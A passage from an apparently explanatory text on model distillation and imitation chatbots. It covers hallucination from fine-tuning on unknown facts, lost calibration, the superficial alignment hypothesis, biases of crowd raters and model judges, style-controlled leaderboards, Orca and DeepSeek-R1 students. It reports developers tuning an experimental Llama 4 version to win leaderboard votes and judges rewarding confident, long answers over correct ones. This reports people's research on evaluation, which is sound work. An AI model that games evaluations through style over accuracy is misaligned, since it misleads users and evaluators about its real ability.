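A student might also get worse at questions it could answer before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, one of Google's base models, and short factual questions generated from Wikidata, a public database. They first checked what the model knew by asking each question with ten prompts, each containing different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a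 fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten epochs (passes through the data), the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the dataset, and the unknown facts had become harmful. A linear formula described the results well:

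$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce. If half of the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

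The damage was clearest when each dataset contained facts of only one kind.

| Base model's success on the facts in the training data | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on facts the base model always got right, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
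| Only sampled answers sometimes right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on facts it did not know, the model failed almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. The training answers were correct, and no teacher model had written them. The harm came from the mismatch between the answers and the model's knowledge, as the argument about human experts predicts.

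On the half-unknown dataset, replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" cut the model's errors by more than half but also reduced its correct answers. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it answered 36% of all test questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% without the change. Gekhman and colleagues say that Meta took findings like these into account for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the base model knew.

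These results don't transfer directly to the 2023 chatbots. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on answers of a few words, and most of the damage came after many more epochs than imitation models usually get. The Berkeley group trained for a single epoch, so their students probably lost little of their earlier knowledge this way. The gain from local imitation is consistent with this, since one epoch could help LLaMA use facts it already knew without teaching it many new ones. A student could still learn to guess on unfamiliar questions without forgetting anything.

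Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that only three epochs of fine-tuning on unknown facts severely damaged a model's recall of facts it had already learned. They invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, university and degree subject), taught some of these facts to a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, through further pretraining, and held others back. When they made one attribute entirely unknown in the fine-tuning data, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model had already learned about. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell.

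Whether the data mixed known facts with unknown ones mattered more than the total amount of new material. Accuracy fell slowly at first as the researchers added unknown facts about an attribute, as long as the data still included some known ones. Without those known facts, even a small number of unknown ones did serious harm. For imitation, this suggests that the riskiest demonstrations are on subjects the student knows nothing about, such as events after its pretraining.

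Dang and colleagues also looked at the models' attention, which is the weight a model gives each earlier token when predicting the next one. After training on unknown facts, models gave less weight to the person's name in the question, the only part that identifies the right answer. Including a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and much of the accuracy. The researchers repeated key experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

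### Calibration lost in distillation

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The student in the invented example is badly calibrated because it sounds as sure as its teacher but is right half as often.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that students don't automatically inherit their teachers' calibration or habit of declining to answer when unsure. Developers usually report only a main score, and a student that nearly matches its teacher on that score may not match it on other abilities, such as calibration. Wang proposes that anyone who publishes a distilled model should state which abilities they checked and which got worse. The paper contains no new measurements, so it shows that calibration can be lost but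 not how much a typical chatbot student loses.

Training on the teacher's full token probabilities would not necessarily help, because they reflect the teacher's knowledge, and a student that has never encountered a fact should assign it a much lower probability.

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, study a related problem, in which a distilled model becomes less truthful but still performs well on the distillation task. After distillation, they adjusted small GPT-2 students (at most 760 million parameters) using pairs of good and bad answers, while limiting how much the rest of the model's behaviour could change. Truthfulness improved by 1.6% to 4.8% on their measure, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. They did not measure calibration.

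### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If fine-tuning adds little knowledge and changes style quickly, it may only choose a style. Zhou and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2023, when they introduced LIMA, a chatbot made by fine-tuning LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", that is, which of its existing ways of writing to use.

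*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) supports the hypothesis. When prompts included worked examples and rough hints about content, base models' answers resembled fine-tuned models' answers as closely as the fine-tuned models' answers resembled each other. However, the hints supplied part of the content. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier studies, which showed that simple methods can achieve part of what fine-tuning does, but not how much.

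In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples and sorted the errors by type. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They also trained Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples from the task itself. The model trained on LIMA scored 14.7% on grade-school maths and 21% on multi-step questions. The models trained on each task's own examples scored 46.5% and 36%.

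Their evidence on facts is more ambiguous. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining. Training the model on older multi-step questions raised its score on the direct questions about these events from 8% to 32% before it had seen any of the news. That training contained no facts about the events, so the gain must have come from better use of information the model already had, a more suitable answer format or better guesses. They also report that a model trained this way was better at learning and using the news afterwards.

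Gekhman and colleagues provide an argument against the strict version of the hypothesis without relying on reasoning tasks. Their datasets all used the same short format, but the choice of facts changed how well the model used its knowledge. On facts that the base model sometimes got right, the model scored 60.1% after training on well-known facts and 69.9% after training on other facts the base model sometimes got right.

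Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms, because nobody had said how much a model could gain from fine-tuning before the change stopped being superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They ask how long the shortest program is that reaches a score of at least $\delta$ on task $T$, given free use of a model with weights $\theta$:

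$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks would need a very long program without the model but need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

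On this definition, the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues saw don't refute the hypothesis, because several thousand examples contain little information compared with a model's weights. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that models fresh from pretraining could need programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance, while fully fine-tuned models reached the same performance with far shorter ones. Fine-tuning therefore made abilities much easier to reach, which is a larger effect than a change of format. The researchers also deliberately set no threshold for what counts as a short program.

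All of these results fit the weaker claim that fine-tuning mostly brings out facts the model already has, but the maths scores and Gekhman and colleagues' comparison don't fit the stronger claim that it teaches only format. This distinction also matters for student models that learn from reasoning traces, which are discussed two sections later.

### Removing the teacher's knowledge from its answers

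If a student can't absorb its teacher's knowledge, a developer could try to leave that knowledge out of the demonstrations. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, attempt this with a method called CoDIT. It needs two versions of the teacher, one from before it was trained as an assistant and one from after. Both versions give a probability to each possible next token $v$, and the method scores the token by the difference:

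$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{after}}(v) - \log P_{\text{before}}(v)$$

The method adds the highest-scoring token to the answer. Knowledge that both versions share should cancel out, leaving the behaviour that the assistant training added. To keep the text sensible, it considers only tokens whose probability in the trained version is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained version gives "The" a probability of 0.35 as the first word of an answer and "Here" 0.30, while the earlier version gives them 0.25 and 0.02. The score is the natural log of the ratio between the two versions' probabilities, so "The" scores 0.34 and "Here" scores 2.71, and the answer starts with "Here". Later the answer has to name the capital of Tanzania, and the trained version gives "Dodoma" 0.90 and "Dar" 0.05. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, any token below 0.09 (0.1 times the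 highest probability) is ruled out, so "Dodoma" is chosen whatever probabilities the earlier version gave. Facts to which the teacher gives a high probability would therefore be kept, and the method may change wording and structure more than it removes knowledge.

Ichinose and colleagues had three teachers answer about 250,000 real user prompts, both normally and with CoDIT, and trained three students on each set of answers. In all nine pairings, the CoDIT student scored higher on WildBench, a test made from real conversations, by an average of 3.6 points. It also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After correction for answer length, the win rate was lower with CoDIT in one pairing (44.1% against 47.9%). On MT-Bench, a smaller test, CoDIT helped in only five of the nine. A model judge rated the two sets of answers about equally good,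 and the researchers infer that CoDIT made the answers more useful for training without improving their quality.

Model judges scored all of these tests. If leaving out the teacher's knowledge reduces guessing, the CoDIT students should make fewer factual errors and decline more of the questions they can't answer, but these tests did not measure either.

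## Why raters judged the imitators to be nearly as good as ChatGPT

Training on ChatGPT's answers had barely changed the Berkeley imitators' benchmark scores, yet crowd raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The raters compared two fluent, well-organised answers without an answer key and said which they preferred. Experiments with planted errors and altered tone suggest that raters in this position miss most factual mistakes, and miss more when the tone is confident. Language models used as judges catch more of the mistakes but have their own biases.

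### The Berkeley ratings

Gudibande and colleagues recruited 71 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers lived in English-speaking countries and had at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating. For each prompt, a worker saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers collected three ratings for each of 255 prompts and took the majority view. They paid workers about $15 an hour and spent roughly $5,000 on ratings.

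The human evaluation left out prompts that closely resembled any in the training data, so that a student couldn't do well by repeating a memorised answer. It also left out prompts about code and prompts in other languages, because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers. This was sensible, but it helped the students, since coding was one of their weakest subjects. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT solved 72.2% of the HumanEval coding problems at the first attempt, more than four times as many as LLaMA 13B did after training on ShareGPT.

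The 70% figure also counts ties in the student's favour. A rater who chose at random among the three options would call the student equal or better two-thirds of the time. A student as good as ChatGPT would reach 70% if raters called 40% of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly. A tie might mean that the answers were equally good, or only that the rater couldn't see the difference.

The ratings were still a fair guide to which imitators were better than others. They rose with the size of the base model and stayed about level as the amount of imitation data grew, broadly as the benchmark scores did. But they were a poor guide to how far the imitators were from ChatGPT, which was what the parity claims were about.

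Gudibande and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same prompts and answers to rate, following the procedure Vicuna's developers had used for their 90% claim. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd raters', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. The researchers thought this could mean that a model judge is a cheap substitute for crowd raters, or that it makes some of the same mistakes as they do.

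### An answer with the right layout and the wrong content

One of the prompts asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program by trial and error. In REINFORCE, the program chooses actions using a rule called a policy, adds up the reward it receives and makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely. Luck makes the total noisy, so the program learns slowly. An actor-critic method keeps the policy, called the actor, and adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. The program can then learn from whether a result was better or worse than expected, which reduces the noise.

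ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list and a closing summary. ChatGPT listed three changes, and most of its answer was correct, but all four differences the imitation model listed were wrong.

| The imitation model's claim | The error |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic methods have one critic, while REINFORCE has one for each action | REINFORCE has no critic |
| Actor-critic methods have one actor, while REINFORCE has one for each action | REINFORCE has a single policy for all actions |
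| Actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor together, while REINFORCE learns them separately | The policy and the actor are the same thing |
| Actor-critic methods choose actions with an optimistic estimate of value, while REINFORCE uses the critic's estimate | REINFORCE has no critic, and an actor-critic method doesn't need an optimistic estimate |

A rater who knew that REINFORCE has no critic could reject two of the four claims at once. Other raters would have had to look up the algorithms and read fairly technical material to judge a single pair of answers. Even without expertise, a rater could have noticed that the first sentence of the answer gives "policy" as another word for the actor, while the third item in the list treats them as two separate things. But that would have required checking the list against the overview. A rater who only skimmed would have seen two clear,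 orderly answers.

Gudibande and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such answers occurred.

### How many false statements crowd raters notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the effect of tone directly. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowd workers marked each answer for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

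| Tone of the answer | Share with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In answers written with no instruction about tone, crowd workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. In authoritative answers, they reported less than a tenth as many. They also ranked the three tones for accuracy in the opposite order from the researchers, with the cautious answers last. The cautious answers were the most accurate by the researchers' count, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

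Each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 60 answers, because the sample covered five kinds of instruction. The differences between 12.5%, 20.3% and 24.6% could therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for chance to explain. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased.

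The instructions told the crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers who checked both answers for several kinds of error earned £0.60 per pair, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Workers who only gave an overall score earned half as much per pair, which implies less than a minute and a half. That is not much time to research a how-to guide, and a comparison of two learning algorithms is harder to check.

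In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark 900 outputs for ten types of error and another group score the same outputs from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Workers also seemed to let their overall impression affect their judgement of the facts. When the researchers paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, workers marked the answer as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

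In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers. They took 40 of the 80 questions that Vicuna's developers had written, leaving out those that needed expertise or creative writing. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question, and the researchers edited these by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors and some contained the mistakes of a person learning English. Each type came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

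The researchers ranked the twelve types with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If types A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. The judges were 377 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and two language models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's early model Claude-1.

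| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

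By the formula, the crowd would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, and the experts would do so 31% of the time. If both answers were the same length, the one with major errors would still score 41% with the crowd. The crowd's ratings are close together because crowd workers often called answers equal and often disagreed. The experts' ratings are less precise because they judged only 200 comparisons, against 5,280 for the whole design.

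These questions were meant to be easy enough for anyone to judge, yet the crowd barely distinguished true answers from false ones. The Berkeley raters had harder material, and their pairs didn't differ in length or grammar in ways that might have hinted at the better answer. Together, the two studies make it quite plausible that the students' 70% came largely from errors that nobody noticed, but they don't prove it, because neither re-examined the Berkeley answers.

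### What model judges reward

GPT-4 caught the major errors in Wu and Aji's answers far more reliably than the crowd did. But both GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, and rated correct answers in poor English below answers with major errors. Wu and Aji found explanations in which GPT-4 identified an answer's factual errors but still preferred that answer.

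GPT-4 penalised errors more when Wu and Aji had it judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Its accuracy ratings put the short correct answers (1158) well above the long ones with minor errors (993). Crowd workers did not improve when asked only about accuracy, rating short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955. GPT-4 could apparently already recognise many of the errors but gave them too little weight in a single overall verdict, while the crowd workers mostly hadn't found them.

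The preference for long answers also affected public rankings. AlpacaEval, a test from 2023, has GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, and reports the share of comparisons the model wins. Wang and colleagues ran it on versions of LLaMA 13B trained on different datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in its answers. They then built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more distinct tokens, regardless of meaning. Its win rates were generally too high, but they accounted for 91% of the variation in the win rates from GPT-4's judgments.

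Longer answers are often more helpful, and a two-word reply to a request for advice should lose, so a high correlation doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged answers by length alone. Wang and colleagues don't believe it did. But a model could do well on a test of knowledge and still win few comparisons. The version trained on Flan V2, a collection of academic language tasks with answers averaging 31 tokens, had the highest MMLU score of the group when tested without examples (50.6) but won 3.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The version trained on ShareGPT, where answers averaged 358 tokens, scored 49.3 on MMLU and won 70.5%.

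Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (*Style Outweighs Substance*, 2024) tested later judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. They took the answers of their top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, changed one aspect of them at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
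|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because the false version changed one fact while the sarcastic version changed every sentence. Still, a wrong answer would probably leave a user worse off than a short one, but the judge penalised the short one almost five times as heavily.

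Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness alongside their overall preference. Across models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the results from the altered answers, because a judge that gives all the scores together may choose an answer first and then adjust the style score to match. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers similarly reported factual errors in answers that were merely off topic.

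### Experts who marked answers one at a time

Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 annotators, all researchers or university students, to judge answers to 332 prompts, and encouraged them to look things up. For each answer, an annotator first decided whether it was acceptable on its own, meaning that it did what the prompt asked, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. The annotator then compared it with another model's answer.

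Most of the annotators' results agreed with GPT-4's. The exception was a pair of LLaMA models. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a mixture of human-written answers and answers from OpenAI's models, and the other had 65 billion and was trained on only the human-written part. On AlpacaEval the small model won 48.6% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 and the large one won 43.4%, but the annotators found the large model's answers acceptable more often.

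The benchmarks strongly support the annotators. The large model scored 60.4 on MMLU and 60.0 on grade-school maths, and the small one scored 44.8 and 25.0. Training on OpenAI's answers had apparently given the small model a style that GPT-4 preferred, but not enough knowledge or skill to make up for its smaller size. This is a single reversal between two models that the annotators never compared directly, so it can't show how often model judges make this mistake. It does suggest that rating studies would benefit from asking annotators whether an answer contains a significant error, because that gives them a reason to look for one and makes a better-looking answer beside it less distracting.

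The annotators also agreed with one another fairly well. On 119 examples that two of them marked, their agreement was 0.84 on whether an answer was acceptable and 0.72 on which of two answers was better, though Wang and colleagues calculated the second figure differently to allow for ties.

### Correcting ratings for length and layout

Developers of rankings have kept the same judges but tried to estimate the effect of style and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length in GPT-4's judgments. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model being tested and the difference in length between the two answers. It then calculates a win rate with the effect of length removed.

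LMSYS, the group that made Vicuna, added a similar correction in August 2024 to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each chatbot has a strength $s$ and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths. Elo's formula is the same thing on another scale. Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

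$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features are the answer's length and its counts of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, $x$ can be the difference divided by the sum, so comparing a 600-token answer with a 200-token one gives $x = 400/800 = 0.5$.

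Suppose, with invented numbers, that A always writes 600 tokens and B always writes 200, and that A wins 60% of the votes. Without style terms, the difference in strength is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, or about 70 Elo points. Now suppose that votes on many other pairs of models give a length effect of $\beta = 1$. Length then contributes $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ to $z$, which leaves a difference in strength of $0.41 - 0.5 = -0.09$. At equal length, A would win about 48% of the votes, so it drops from 70 points above B to 16 below.

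Estimating $\beta$ requires comparisons in which the difference in length varies. If the same model wins more often when its answer is longer, the fitted $\beta$ is positive. But an answer may be longer because it covers something the other one left out. The formula treats useful length and padding the same way, so it may lower a model's score for content that made its answer better.

*RainbowPO* reports that length control raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. The corrected judge therefore agrees better with human voters, but this is little evidence of accuracy, because those voters have no answer key either. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between two preference rankings, Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena, and 0.94 between two collections of tests with known answers, LiveBench and HELM. Correlations between the preference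 rankings and the tests were only 0.40 to 0.68.

Developers can still influence the corrected scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length given to a single fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Researchers continued to use the measure despite this, including Ichinose and colleagues, who tested their CoDIT students with it in 2026.

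### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version Meta released. In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The released version entered the ranking at about 32nd.

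With style control, the experimental version ranked fifth instead of second, so the correction removed only a small part of its advantage over the released one. Some of the difference may have been real quality, since the two were different models. But the correction accounted for length and layout, not for flattery, jokes or emojis. LMArena then tried correcting for emojis and positive tone as well, and later that year it made style control the default for its rankings. A developer who knows which features the correction includes can still look for one that it leaves out.

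### Why style control would not have exposed the imitators

Style control does little for a student trained on ChatGPT's answers, because it adjusts for differences in style and imitation removes most of them. In the actor-critic example, the two answers are about equally long and each contains one list. Every $x_k$ is close to zero, so the style terms add almost nothing and the corrected result is nearly the same as the raw vote. If the voters didn't notice that one answer was false, the formula can't correct for that. Style control would be more useful for comparing an imitation model with one trained on short human-written answers, because their styles differ.

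Someone has to check the facts to find the false answer. Gudibande and colleagues recommend subject experts and harder prompts, and Hosking and colleagues suggest trained raters with an incentive to be careful. Feuer and colleagues avoid preferences altogether. Their SOS-Bench combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, with more than 150,000 items that all have known answers. Tests like these miss much of what people want from a chatbot, such as good advice or a well-written letter, but a student model can't raise its score on a question about REINFORCE by sounding confident.

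## When imitation does pass on capability

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. Later developers chose their data more deliberately, and some of their student models improved by wide margins on tests with known answers. These projects used teacher models that wrote out their reasoning, stronger base models as students, or much more data, and often made several of these changes at once. The gains were largest in mathematics and other subjects where a model can work towards an answer in steps. The evidence that students gained factual knowledge is much weaker.

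### Orca and GPT-4's explanations

Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft published *Orca* in June 2023, shortly after the Berkeley paper. They thought earlier students had learned little partly because the teachers' answers were shallow. They took prompts from Flan V2, a collection of academic tasks whose answers are usually a few words long, and preceded them with a system message (an instruction that comes before the user's request). One of the 16 messages told the teacher to think step by step and justify its steps. Another asked for an explanation that a five-year-old could follow. ChatGPT answered about five million of these prompts and GPT-4 about one million.

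A student model can learn more from a worked answer than from a final answer alone. If the demonstration for "What is 17 × 24?" is just "408", the student has to learn to produce the product in one go, which helps very little with 18 × 23. If the demonstration first includes the steps 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, the student is also trained to predict those tokens, and each is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it. The same method works for other numbers, so it recurs across demonstrations like a list layout, unlike a single fact such as the capital of Tanzania. When the student later writes its own steps, it can use them to predict the answer.

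Orca and Vicuna both started from LLaMA 13B. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the two models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and AGIEval, which uses questions from exams such as the SAT. The prompts contained no examples.

| Test | Vicuna 13B | Orca 13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| AGIEval | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |

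Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard and matched ChatGPT, but scored 17.7 points below GPT-4. On AGIEval, Orca scored 12.4 points above Vicuna and 20.3 below GPT-4.

A better base model can't explain this gain, but richer answers may not explain all of it. Orca also had more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna, and its prompts were much more like the test questions. When the researchers trained it without ChatGPT's five million answers, its AGIEval score fell to about 37. GPT-4's explanations therefore account for most of the lead over Vicuna, although there were a million of them, 14 times as many examples as Vicuna had.

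### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the ability first developed in an earlier version, R1-Zero, which learned without any demonstrations. The developers gave a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and had it write 16 solutions to each. A program checked the solutions and rewarded the correct ones. Each solution then received a score relative to the others in its group:

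$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$ and $G$ is the number of solutions. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, ignoring a second reward for the right layout. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

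R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers fixed this in R1 by adding several thousand demonstrations and further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek then used R1 to teach much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples DeepSeek had selected with R1, according to the model cards cited in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). About three-quarters of the samples were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only traces that reached the right answer. Because R1 was DeepSeek's own model, the students are not imitation models like Vicuna, but they too learned only from text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up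 with the GPTs* (2026) describes them as trained on R1's full token probabilities, which conflicts with the model cards.

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and four students. The top row, for the 32-billion-parameter base model, comes from separate tests in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), so comparisons with it are approximate. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

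| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before distillation | 16.8 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The 32B student closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap to its teacher on AIME and about three-quarters on GPQA Diamond. By comparison, in Wang and colleagues' tests, training LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT closed about a fifth of its gap to ChatGPT on grade-school maths.

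DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32B base model. The result scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled student, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). One possible reason is that the scoring formula has nothing to reinforce when every solution in a group is wrong. In Hu, Lu and colleagues' tests, eight attempts by Qwen2.5-32B included a correct answer for only 46.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, so a group of eight would be no help on more than half of problems this hard. A demonstration from R1 gives the student a complete solution from the start. However, the comparison leaves out the teacher's training. DeepSeek had to run reinforcement learning on a far larger model before it had any traces to copy.

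### Reasoning gains and knowledge gains

AIME problems need few facts beyond school mathematics, while GPQA Diamond tests scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. From the 32B student to the 7B student, the MATH score falls by only 1.5 points, but the GPQA Diamond score falls by 13. The 1.5B student scores 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. We would expect this pattern if the traces taught methods and the student's facts came from pretraining. But smaller students also score much lower on AIME, so weaker reasoning could explain some of the drop on GPQA Diamond.

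*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six R1 students with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family on easier problems, which people had also solved. The figures are average accuracy across the six models in each group.

| Task | Instruction-tuned models | R1 students | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | 97.8 | 98.2 | +0.4 |
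| Arithmetic in words | 97.2 | 97.8 | +0.6 |
| Syllogisms | 83.9 | 96.4 | +12.5 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 91.7 | 93.3 | +1.6 |
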